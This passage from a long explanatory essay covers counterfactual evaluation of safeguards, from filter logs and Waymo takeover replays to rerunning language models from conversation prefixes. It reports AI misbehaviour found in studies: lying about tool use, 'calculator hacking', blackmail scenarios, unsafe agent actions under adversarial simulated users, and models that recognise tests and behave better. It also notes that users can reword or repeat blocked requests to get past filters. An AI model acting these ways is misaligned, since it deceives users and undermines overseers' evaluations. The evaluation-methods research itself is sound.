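|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 6.5% |
| 20% (exchangeability) | 10.5% |
| 35% | 16.5% |
| 50% | 22.5% |
| 100% | 42.5% |

An analyst can also use the table to work backwards from a decision. Suppose a company would refuse to loosen its filter if the unfiltered rate were above 15%. The rate exceeds 15% when the flagged high-risk conversations have a harm rate above about 31%, roughly one and a half times the rate among the unflagged ones. The company then only has to decide whether a classifier that reads the full text could plausibly pick out requests with a harm rate that much higher than the rest, rather than defend 20% as exactly right. Most classifiers surely could.

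*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops this approach for settings such as consumer finance and criminal justice, where researchers see outcomes only for selected cases. The analyst limits how far the average outcome of unselected cases may differ from that of selected cases with the same covariates, then reports the resulting range. For example, an analyst might assume that flagged conversations are at least as harmful as unflagged ones in the same risk group and at most twice as harmful. The harm rate with the filter off then lies between 10.5% and 18.5%. This is much narrower than 2.5% to 45%, mostly because of the assumed factor of two, which the analyst can't confirm from the log. The paper recommends basing such limits on knowledge of the field or on the research design.

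### Running the filter without letting it act

The missing outcomes exist if the filter only records its verdict, as with AWS's "Detect" setting for testing a filter. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (AWS, 2026) describes a newer service that returns numeric scores at any step of an agent's work and lets the developer decide whether to block, pass, retry or log. Even when the developer blocks, the scores show an analyst how close each case was to the threshold.

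*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a large shadow deployment, in which the system logs its decisions without acting on them. Anthropic ran the two-stage system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At that rate, a million exchanges would include 500 flagged ones, each containing Sonnet 4.5's own answer if no other safeguard intervened.

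The run was meant to measure how often the system would fire and how much computing power it would need. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report it as a share of all production queries. Somebody would have to grade the flagged answers to find out how many were harmless, which would also give the harm rate that an ordinary log lacks.

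Log-only operation is easiest to justify for a new filter that isn't yet protecting anyone. If an older filter stays on during the trial, users are no worse off than before. But the analyst sees only what the older filter lets through, so positivity still fails for requests both filters would stop.

### Just above and just below the threshold

When a filter acts at a fixed score, cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, but only those above it get the intervention. Comparing the two groups is called a *regression discontinuity* design. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used this design on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. A classifier scored each comment from 0 to 1 for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above one threshold and deleted those above a higher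 one, and the researchers studied comments within 0.05 of either threshold.

The thresholds were not strict. Users could report a comment that scored below one, and other systems could exempt a comment that scored above it. The researchers therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in the outcome at the threshold by the jump in the probability of intervention:

$$\text{effect at } t = \frac{E(Y\mid S \text{ just above } t) - E(Y\mid S \text{ just below } t)}{P(R=1\mid S \text{ just above } t) - P(R=1\mid S \text{ just below } t)}.$$

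If the chance of deletion rises from 10% to 90% at the threshold and the share of users who post again falls from 60% to 52%, the estimated effect of a deletion is −8/0.8 = −10 percentage points.

In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment reduced later rule-breaking, even by other participants, while hiding one had no clear effect. The effect on other participants is a real example of interference.

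Horta Ribeiro and colleagues measured what people did after the intervention, which Facebook could record on both sides of the threshold. An evaluator estimating a model's unfiltered harm rate has outcomes only below the threshold. Answers just below it still show roughly what the model would have written just above it. The outcomes below the threshold can also reveal a failure of exchangeability. Suppose the evaluator sorts the 2,000 unflagged high-risk conversations by the classifier's score and finds these harm rates.

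| Unflagged high-risk conversations, by score | Conversations | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| Second quarter | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| Third quarter | 500 | 115 | 23% |
| Highest quarter, just below the threshold | 500 | 175 | 35% |

The average is still 20%, but it is now a poor guess for conversations that scored higher than all of these. If the flagged conversations would have been at least as harmful as the highest-scoring quarter, the rate with the filter off is at least 16.5%. The evaluator has replaced an arbitrary limit with one that the log supports, although the log doesn't show whether the rate levels off or keeps rising to 90% at the top of the scale.

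The comparison also assumes that people can't adjust their requests to stay below the threshold. Facebook's commenters had little opportunity to do that. But if users can reword blocked requests until they pass, many of the requests just below the threshold will come from determined users, so the evaluator should use only each user's first attempt. The requests that Anthropic's August update newly allowed aren't a good source of additional cases near the threshold, because Anthropic also retrained the classifier, and those requests don't all score just above the old limit.

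### Releasing a few at random

The most direct remedy is to let through a small random share of what the filter would block. Stripe, a payments company, does this with suspected fraud. In the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat, then a product group manager at Stripe, gives an example of why. A company trains a model to block fraudulent payments, retrains it a year later on newer data, and gets a much worse model. The first model had been blocking the most obvious fraud, so the newer data contained few examples of it.

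Manapat uses invented figures to show how releasing some payments at random lets a company estimate the fraud among all those it would otherwise block. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the blocking threshold. The company lets a random 5% of these through and finds that 4,000 of the 5,000 are fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20, so the full 100,000 would have contained about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50 and went through. The model therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%.

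This is inverse probability weighting, but the analyst doesn't have to model the chance of release, as they would with an ordinary log, because the company set it. The company uses a random number to choose which flagged cases to release, so exchangeability holds among those flagged, whatever information the classifier used. Positivity holds wherever the chance of release is above zero.

In the log of 20,000 conversations, releasing 1% of the 8,000 flagged high-risk ones gives 80 observations. If 28 of the answers turn out to be harmful, the estimated harm rate is 35%, with a standard error of

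$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35\times 0.65}{80}} \approx 5.3 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The overall rate with the filter off is then 16.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 21%. This interval, based on eighty graded answers, replaces the earlier range of 2.5% to 45% and excludes the 10.5% that the other methods gave.

Manapat considers it wasteful to release all flagged cases at the same rate, because a company learns most from the cases its classifier is least certain about, and its losses are highest when it releases the cases the classifier is surest about. Stripe lets through many payments that score just above the threshold but very few that score near 100, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. For each payment, the system logs the score, the probability of release, the original decision and the action actually taken.

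Small release probabilities make the estimate unstable, though. If 1,000 of the flagged conversations had extreme scores and the company released one in 1,000, it would expect to see a single answer. That answer would represent 5% of all traffic, so the estimated harm rate would change by five percentage points depending on whether it was harmful. The company might as well release none of these conversations and report lower and upper bounds instead. The bounds would also be five points apart, and the company wouldn't have to answer any of these highly suspicious requests.

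### Who pays for the missing answers

Stripe can measure the cost of its experiment in dollars. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses for evaluation. In the invented log, getting the 80 observations meant releasing 28 harmful answers. Halving the standard error would take 320 releases, including about 112 harmful answers.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues give two reasons why such experiments are hard to justify in content moderation. Leaving some users unmoderated means leaving up content that may hurt others, and malicious people could exploit the randomness. The second problem can be severe for an AI filter. If each flagged request has a separate 1% chance of release, a user who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered answer. A company could reduce this risk by randomizing once for each user and topic, so that repeated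 attempts get the same result.

Anthropic blocked nearly all biology queries at Fable 5's launch because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. Randomly releasing even a small share of such requests is too risky, since one answer could be enough to cause that harm. Random release therefore suits low-stakes requests that a filter blocks, such as questions about blue lips or the chances of surviving a cancer. An evaluator can't apply the harm rate from those releases to requests about pathogens. Those requests need either bounds on the harm rate or a way to obtain the model's answer without giving it to the person who asked.

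## What have self-driving cars shown about replaying an interrupted decision?

An evaluator who can make a system face the interrupted decision again doesn't have to infer the missing outcome from other cases. Companies that test self-driving cars have done this for years. A trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous or merely odd. The industry calls this a *disengagement*. The log shows how the operator drove, but not whether the car would have hit anything if the software had kept driving.

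Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has probably made the best-documented attempt to estimate what a car would have done if its operator had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact between the company's cars and another object in part of the Phoenix area, and adds the contacts that operators had apparently prevented. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with operators in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. Waymo has long since replaced that software, so the results don't describe its current cars, but the method is still instructive.

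For each takeover, the company's engineers went through up to five steps.

1. Put a simulated car where the real one was just before the takeover, with the same orientation, speed and acceleration, and feed it the recorded sensor data.
2. Run the driving software from there, in the version the car was using at the time.
3. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
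4. If it does, replace what that road user did after the takeover with the output of a model of human reactions.
5. If the two still touch, grade the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

If Waymo had used its newest software in step 2, the software would have looked better than it was, because engineers had improved it by studying these same takeovers.

Unlike the statistical methods, replay needs no comparison cases, so it works even for situations in which operators always take over. It also doesn't matter if the operator noticed something that nobody recorded, because the engineers aren't comparing this drive with another one. The accuracy of replay depends instead on how well the simulator reproduces the car and its surroundings.

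### Forty-seven contacts

In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulated car touched nothing. It made contact in 27 cases, and the real cars had 20 contacts, for a total of 47. Two of the real contacts happened after a takeover and, according to the simulation, would have been somewhat worse without it. Schwall and colleagues count those two by their simulated outcomes, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

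If the 99.9% refers to the same miles, there were more than 29,000 takeovers, or at least one every 210 miles. Only a tiny fraction involved safety. Without replay, an analyst who made no assumptions about the takeovers could say only that they had prevented between zero and tens of thousands of contacts.

| Kind of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, typical of intersections | 1 | 14 |
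| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stopped car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The two columns differ so much because the takeovers changed the mix of crashes in the log as well as their number. Judging by the actual contacts alone, Waymo's main problem was being rear-ended. An operator waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that, but can often brake for a driver who ignores a stop sign, so operators prevented most of the angled collisions.

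They had also removed most of the serious contacts. Of the 47 contacts, 17 had at least a 10% chance of injuring someone, and 13 of those were simulated. None of the 47 reached the upper two of the four severity grades.

### The car that didn't slow down

The third step has a flaw, which Schwall and colleagues explain with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car detects a pedestrian near a crosswalk and begins to slow, with another car behind it. The operator judges that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the software keeps slowing the Waymo car, but the car behind moves as recorded, without braking, and the two cars overlap.

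That collision would probably not have happened, because the driver behind would have seen the Waymo car slowing and braked too. The recording of the car behind is post-event data. It shows how that driver responded to the operator's driving, but the replay uses it as if the driver had been responding to the software's driving.

In an invented example, both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), 20 metres apart, and the software would have braked to a stop at 3 m/s². If the car behind holds its recorded speed, it hits the simulated car after about 3.7 seconds. If its driver instead reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², it stops about 7 metres behind the simulated car.

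Waymo's fourth step deals with this by modelling the other driver. The models cover reaction time and the limits of human braking and steering, with separate versions for trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, and Waymo calibrated them on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. (An evaluator who replays a language model has to simulate its users and tools for the same reason.)

But this correction only catches false collisions, because Waymo models another road user's reaction only if the recorded path overlaps with the simulated car. Suppose a driver is about to pull out of a side street, sees the Waymo car brake because the operator has taken over, and stays put. If the software would not have braked, the simulated car passes safely in the replay while the other car still waits. Nobody looks at the case again, although without the takeover the driver might have pulled out and the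 cars might have collided.

### What to keep from the later recording

It would also be a mistake to discard everything recorded after the takeover. In one of the simulated contacts, late at night, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane. The software would have braked to a stop. Schwall and colleagues kept the other car's recorded path in the simulation because they judged from its driving that the driver was badly impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved. In the simulation, it hits the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph. If they were right about the driver, the path recorded after the takeover is the best evidence of what the other car would have done.

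*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) measured what is lost by ignoring such evidence. A driving world model is a generative model that produces video of what a car's camera would see. Developers often use one to predict what would have happened if the car had, say, accelerated, and give it only the footage from before that point. If the real recording later shows a red car emerging from a side street, the model doesn't have that footage and may generate an empty junction.

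In real traffic, no one can observe what would have happened if a car had acted differently, so the researchers used a driving simulator in which they could rerun the same situation. For each of 186 cases, they recorded the original drive, a rerun in which the car accelerated, braked or stopped, and a rerun with the same change but without the other vehicle's maneuver. They then scored each generated video from 0, if it matched the rerun without the maneuver, to 1, if it matched the rerun with it.

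| World model | Earlier footage only | Later footage added |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| DrivingWorld | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The researchers added the later footage by shifting it to the viewpoint the camera would have had and having the model fill the gaps. In a simpler version of the method, scores fell back to about 0.4 when the footage came from half a second too early, so the improvement came from information about what happened at the right moment.

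In these tests, the other vehicles followed a script and each prediction covered one second, so nobody could react to the changed driving. Zhang and colleagues warn that over longer periods the later footage would still show behaviour that ought to change. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed would keep walking in the footage.

A replay should therefore keep the recorded path of Zhang and colleagues' red car, which was coming out of the side street whatever the first car did, but not the path of the car behind in Waymo's example, which was responding to the operator. Similarly, data collected after the event in a trial help only with whatever the event left unchanged, and a model with shared covariate effects assumes that those effects did not change. A replay has the advantage that an engineer can watch the recording and decide separately for each road user,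 though this can involve a lot of guesswork, as it did with the wrong-way driver.

### A few seconds and a single reaction

Waymo's replays cover only the seconds after a takeover. Schwall and colleagues think it is feasible to model how another driver would react because there are few plausible things a driver can do in so short a time. The replays also stop at the first impact. The researchers justify this with police data showing that in 99% of comparable crashes between vehicles, no later impact was worse than the first, although the figure for fatal crashes is 95%.

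A more serious limit is that the reaction models are deterministic, so they give only one response to each situation. In the invented example, the car behind stops in time if its driver reacts within just under two seconds. A model with a fixed reaction time of 1.5 seconds predicts no collision, however often the situation occurs. But if one driver in ten takes longer than two seconds, 100 such takeovers would have led to about ten collisions. Schwall and colleagues chose single responses for simplicity and mention probabilities as a possible improvement. Probabilities seem much better for counting rare crashes, which often happen because somebody was slow or distracted.

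Waymo was also assessing itself. It built the driving software, the simulator, the reaction models and the method of grading severity, and the reaction models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. To its credit, the company published many contacts it could have left out, including touches at under 2 mph, and it describes the method as informative rather than definitive. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put Waymo's software in the place of drivers in 72 fatal crashes. The software avoided every crash in which it replaced the driver who had caused the conflict, and 82% of those in which it replaced the driver who had to respond. But they also warn that running each case once, from police reports alone, may give variable results.

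Engineers can check part of a replay. Applied Intuition's *Using Re-Simulation to Verify an AV Stack Against Disengagements* (2021), a post by a company that sells simulation tools, recommends replaying stretches of road on which nobody took over and checking that the simulated car stays close to the real one. This tests whether the simulator reproduces the software's behavior, but it can't reveal the error that arises when the car behind was reacting to a human who had taken over, because on those stretches the other drivers were reacting to the software.

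More recent research hasn't closed this gap for real roads. Zhang and colleagues could score their predictions only because they had built the environment themselves. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) examines how ordinary drivers take over from assistance systems, but acknowledges that its records don't show how a conflict would have developed if the system had stayed on.

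### From counting takeovers to counting crashes

For years, the public heard about takeovers mainly through California, which required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) explains why the raw counts were misleading. Companies train operators to take over whenever they feel even slightly uncomfortable, so many takeovers are unnecessary, and a company with more nervous operators looks worse. Waymo had just reported one disengagement per 11,000 miles in California, about fifty times the distance implied by its Phoenix figures. The places and years differ, and so do the definitions, because the Phoenix paper counts every time the automated mode turned off. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said the reports were not meant for comparing companies.

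California has now dropped them. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report under rules adopted on April 28, some of which take effect later:

- crashes, whatever kind of permit the company holds, and total miles travelled
- occasions when a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
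- system failures after which a test driver took over
- during testing, hard braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, if the car brakes at over 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s

These are better measures of how the cars behave. But when an operator takes over because the car is about to make a bad turn, and nothing has malfunctioned, the takeover apparently no longer has to be reported. Replay is most useful for these takeovers, and outsiders will know less about them than before.

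Replay is less needed now, because cars with nobody at the wheel show what happens when no driver intervenes. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, over 4,000 times as many as in the 2020 paper. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar roads. This is again the company's own analysis, but it uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data.

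*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar result. The researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. They excluded supervised driving because companies don't have to publish its mileage, and they want regulators to require separate mileage figures for driverless and supervised operation. Waymo's driverless cars also get some help from remote human assistants, so its rate describes the software with that help available.

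The driverless record also allows a rough comparison with the old simulations. The 2020 paper reports eight contacts, five of them simulated, in which an airbag in either vehicle deployed or would have. That is about 1.3 per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix have since had 0.30 per million miles. At that rate, there would be only about two such crashes over the distance in the 2020 paper. The simulations may have exaggerated the danger, or the software may have improved a lot since then. The service area and the roads have also changed. To test the simulations properly, a company would have to run the same version of its software on the same roads with and without operators, then compare the simulated crashes from the miles with operators to the real crashes from the miles without them.

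## Can a language model be run again from the moment before?

Text is easier to replay than traffic. Waymo had to simulate a car, a road and the drivers around it to replay a few seconds of traffic. A language model's next answer depends on its weights, its settings, a series of random draws and the preceding text, and the company that runs the model can store all of these. The *prefix* is the part of a conversation or agent run up to a chosen point. If a filter blocked a request, an evaluator can load the prefix that ends just before the block, turn the filter off and run the same model from there.

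The evaluator works through four steps.

1. Cut each flagged conversation at the point where the safeguard first acted.
2. Load the prefix into the same version of the model, with the same system prompt (the company's standing instructions), in a closed environment from which nothing reaches users or live systems.
3. Switch off the safeguard under study and let the model continue, once or several times.
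4. Grade the continuations and deliver none of them.

Rerunning a blocked request with the filter off gives a company the same kind of evidence as releasing a few blocked requests at random, but the person who asked never sees the answer. Graders still see it, so for requests about pathogens the company would need a small group of trusted graders and secure storage. Outsiders mostly can't use this method, because their reruns pass through the filter again. It also doesn't help with a model's own refusals, since there is no separate component to switch off.

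### Draws instead of predictions

The G-formula predicts the outcome of a flagged case with a model that the analyst fitted to unflagged cases. A rerun replaces those predictions with draws from the system itself. If $Y^*_{ik}$ is the grade of the k-th continuation of conversation i, and the evaluator samples K continuations of each of n conversations, the estimate is

$$\hat E_{\text{rerun}}(Y^{r=0}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Y^*_{ik}.$$

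As with Waymo's replays, the analyst doesn't need a similar unflagged case to compare with a flagged one, even if the filter always fires on such requests or acts on details that the analyst can't see. Consistency still matters, so the system in the closed environment has to be the same as the deployed system except for the missing filter.

In the log of 20,000 conversations, the evaluator can keep the 11,500 recorded outcomes and rerun only flagged conversations. Suppose the evaluator randomly picks 400 of the 8,000 flagged high-risk conversations, samples one continuation of each, and finds 140 harmful answers (35%). The estimated overall rate of harmful answers with the filter off is then 16.5% (95% confidence interval about 14.6% to 18.4%). Releasing 80 requests at random gave the same estimate with a wider interval, and it gave users harmful answers.

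Sampling one continuation from each of many conversations estimates a rate more precisely than sampling many continuations from each of a few. Suppose half of the flagged high-risk conversations would turn harmful 70% of the time and the other half never would. Grading one continuation from each of 400 conversations gives a standard error of 2.4 percentage points for the flagged group. Grading ten continuations from each of 40 conversations takes the same amount of work but gives a standard error of 5.8 points, because the result depends heavily on which 40 conversations the evaluator picked.

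### Where to make the cut

The prefix has to contain everything the safeguard had read when it acted. This is simple for an input filter, because the model had not yet written anything. If the filter checks the answer as the model writes it, leaving the partial answer out of the prefix can cause a large error.

In the earlier example of 100 identical requests, the filter stopped 18 of the 20 answers that would have been harmful and none of the others. If the evaluator reruns those 18 conversations from the start of the answer, each new answer has about a 20% chance of being harmful, so on average 3.6 will be. Adding the two harmful answers that got through gives an estimate of 5.6%, when the true rate is 20%. The estimate is too low because the filter stopped those 18 answers when they were turning harmful, and the rerun replaces them with new random samples.

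The evaluator can avoid this in two ways. One is to rerun all 100 conversations from the start of the answer and ignore the recorded outcomes, as the formula above does. The other is to continue from the fragment the model had already written, which is a good reason for a company to store such fragments. If the filter read a complete answer before withholding it, the evaluator should grade that answer.

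When a safeguard blocks an agent's command to delete a directory, the model has already issued the command, and the next step would have been the computer's response to it. To find out what would have happened, the evaluator needs a copy of the directory or a substitute for it.

### OpenAI's simulated deployments

The closest large test of this approach comes from OpenAI, which uses it to forecast how a new model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations users had held with one model, cut them after a user's message, and had the next model write the answer. They changed the model version (A in the earlier notation) but did not remove a safeguard (set R to 0). In a companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note that their rates describe the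 deployed system with its safety measures rather than the model in isolation.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models of the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers reran prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic and had an AI grader look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new answers. They finalized the forecasts before looking at what GPT-5.4 had done in production, although they had improved their method after its release.

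OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour across 60 pairs of a model and a kind of misbehaviour. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the common ones roughly right will correlate well with the actual rates. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a naive forecast that every rate stays the same as GPT-5.2's. In the researchers' main planned test, the simulation did not beat the naive forecast overall (p = 0.66). It was more useful where rates had changed, coming closer than the naive forecast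 in eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two rows show what the method can do. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tool use three times as often as its predecessor, which the old log could not have shown. The worst error is in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate.

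### Two sources of error

A forecast like this can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the rerun doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also rerunning GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own traffic. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{actual rate}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes}}{\text{GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes}}}_{\text{prefix error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\text{GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes}}{\text{actual rate}}}_{\text{environment error}}.$$

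The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight.

Unlike OpenAI, an evaluator who removes a safeguard has prefixes from the same model's own traffic, so the prefix error largely disappears for the short-run question. The environment error remains, and it was the bigger problem in OpenAI's study. Williams and colleagues suspect that its main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production. If they are right, much of the error came from an ordinary engineering fault, which they have since addressed.

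The evaluator can check for such faults by also rerunning some unflagged conversations. Suppose the recorded answers to unflagged high-risk requests were harmful 20% of the time, but reruns of the same requests are harmful only 12% of the time. Then something in the closed environment is wrong, and the reruns of flagged conversations can't be trusted either. A match is reassuring, but less so if flagged requests depend more on tools or attachments than unflagged ones do. OpenAI's study left out conversations with file attachments, and an attachment can be what sets off a filter.

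Even large samples can miss rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Evaluators of a safeguard have an advantage, because its filter has already flagged many of the riskiest requests. Rerunning 10,000 flagged requests could turn up more harmful answers than rerunning a million ordinary ones.

### A model that plays the tools

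Agents are harder to rerun than chatbots because their tools read and change things outside the conversation. An evaluator can rarely restore every file, website and database to the state it was in before the intervention. Rerunning the model on live systems with the safeguard off could cause the damage that the safeguard prevented.

Williams and colleagues had another language model play the tools. When the agent issued a command, this *tool simulator* wrote the result. They tried it on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent by the company's own employees, and gave the simulator several aids:

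- the record of the original run, from which it could copy or adapt results
- the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed container where it could run commands
- a database of past commands and their results
- read-only access to network services

In a test of the simulator, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same prefix and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is about what guessing would give. A different judge might still find flaws that this one missed, particularly since the simulator was also GPT-5.4. Agreement on rates of behavior matters more than realism. When GPT-5.4 continued its own coding runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

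Reusing recorded results in a simulator needs care when the evaluator is removing a safeguard. Suppose a classifier blocked an agent's command to delete a directory, and the agent then listed the files and found them all there. In the rerun, the deletion goes through and the agent again asks for a list. If the simulator copies the recorded result, the list will include the deleted files. The agent may conclude that the command failed and try something more drastic, or it may carry on as if nothing had been deleted. Either way, the rerun now contains data from after the block, and the estimate of the damage will be wrong.

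The simulator should reuse a result recorded after the block only if the blocked action could not have changed it. For example, if a public website was down that afternoon, it would have been down whether or not the directory still existed, so copying that failure makes the rerun more accurate. For the directory, it is safer to run the deletion in the container and use the list the container produces.

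### Turns that don't belong in the prefix

A prefix can also contain text produced after an earlier intervention. Suppose a filter fires at turn 3 of a conversation with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers turns 3 to 6, the user switches back to Fable 5, and the filter fires again at turn 8. An evaluator who reruns Fable 5 from turn 8 gives it a prefix with four answers from Opus 4.8, which would not be there without the filter.

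In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such answers can matter. They had one model write every turn of a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote, then compared the result with conversations the second model had written alone. They tested every pairing of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. One benchmark, Multi-IF, adds new instructions at each of three turns and checks whether the final answer satisfies them all.

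On Multi-IF, GPT-5-nano succeeded 13 percentage points more often after turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8 points less often after turns by GPT-5-nano. About a quarter of the pairings showed a statistically significant effect. Models from the same family are not always interchangeable. Switching among GPT-5 models made almost no difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a passage, but on Multi-IF GPT-5-nano gained 11 points from GPT-5.2's turns. These benchmarks measure skill rather than harm, so an evaluator can't use them to predict which way a harm rate would move. Khraishi and colleagues recommend logging which model wrote each turn, and without that record an evaluator can't find the affected prefixes.

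A denial contaminates an agent's prefix in a similar way, because everything after it comes from an agent that has just been corrected. Rerunning from just before a second denial shows what the agent would have done if the safeguard had acted once and then been switched off. That may be useful to know, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with no safeguard.

The better way to repair such a prefix is to go back to the first intervention and let the model write everything from there, rather than delete the denial and write in what the agent might have done instead. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing, and compares two ways of inserting a sentence into the model's reasoning. Sentences that the model would not plausibly have written had almost no effect on what it did next. Sentences with the intended meaning that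 the model itself produced, when the researchers resampled from the same point, had larger and more consistent effects. A handwritten replacement may therefore look right to the evaluator but fail to influence the model as its own words would have. Going back to the first intervention does make the rerun longer, with more tool results and user messages to simulate.

### What would the user have written next?

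OpenAI's simulations stop after a single answer. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. This finding is plausible for common faults in ordinary chats, where the evaluator counts bad answers one at a time. It is less convincing for a filter, which is partly meant to stop people who keep trying after a refusal.

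*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated workplaces. Another model played a user trying to get the agent to break a rule. In one version, the simulated user read the agent's replies and adapted to them. In the other, it didn't see the agent's previous reply. The table shows how often the agent did something unsafe.

| Agent | User doesn't react | User reacts | User reacts, first turn only |
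|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 22% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 41% | 12% |

Rerunning one answer would have found fewer than a quarter of GPT-4o's failures. These users were all hostile, so the gap is probably much smaller in everyday traffic. But hostile users send a larger share of the requests that a filter flags than of everyday traffic, and the flagged requests are the ones the evaluator needs to rerun.

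The evaluator can rerun the real model to get a single answer without comparison cases, but a whole conversation also requires simulating the user. The user's next message is the L₂ of the sequential G-formula, because it responds to the first answer and affects the second. To model that message from the log, the evaluator needs conversations in which similar users did get an answer. If the filter always fired on such requests, there are none, and the evaluator has to guess how people would behave.

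### The same model on another day

Rerunning a June conversation in December requires the model as it was in June, just as Waymo's replays required the software in use at the time. Rerunning it on a newer version estimates how that version behaves, which is what OpenAI wants to learn about a coming release.

Keeping the weights isn't enough to rerun a conversation under the same conditions. Williams and colleagues found that in many categories the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from one model to the next. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI altered the system prompt and other settings along the way. An evaluator who wants to rerun a flagged conversation later should therefore also store its system prompt, tool definitions and sampling settings, and anything the model had retrieved from memory or the web.

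### Models that notice

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Reruns are harder to recognise as tests because a real person wrote the request. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional evaluations.

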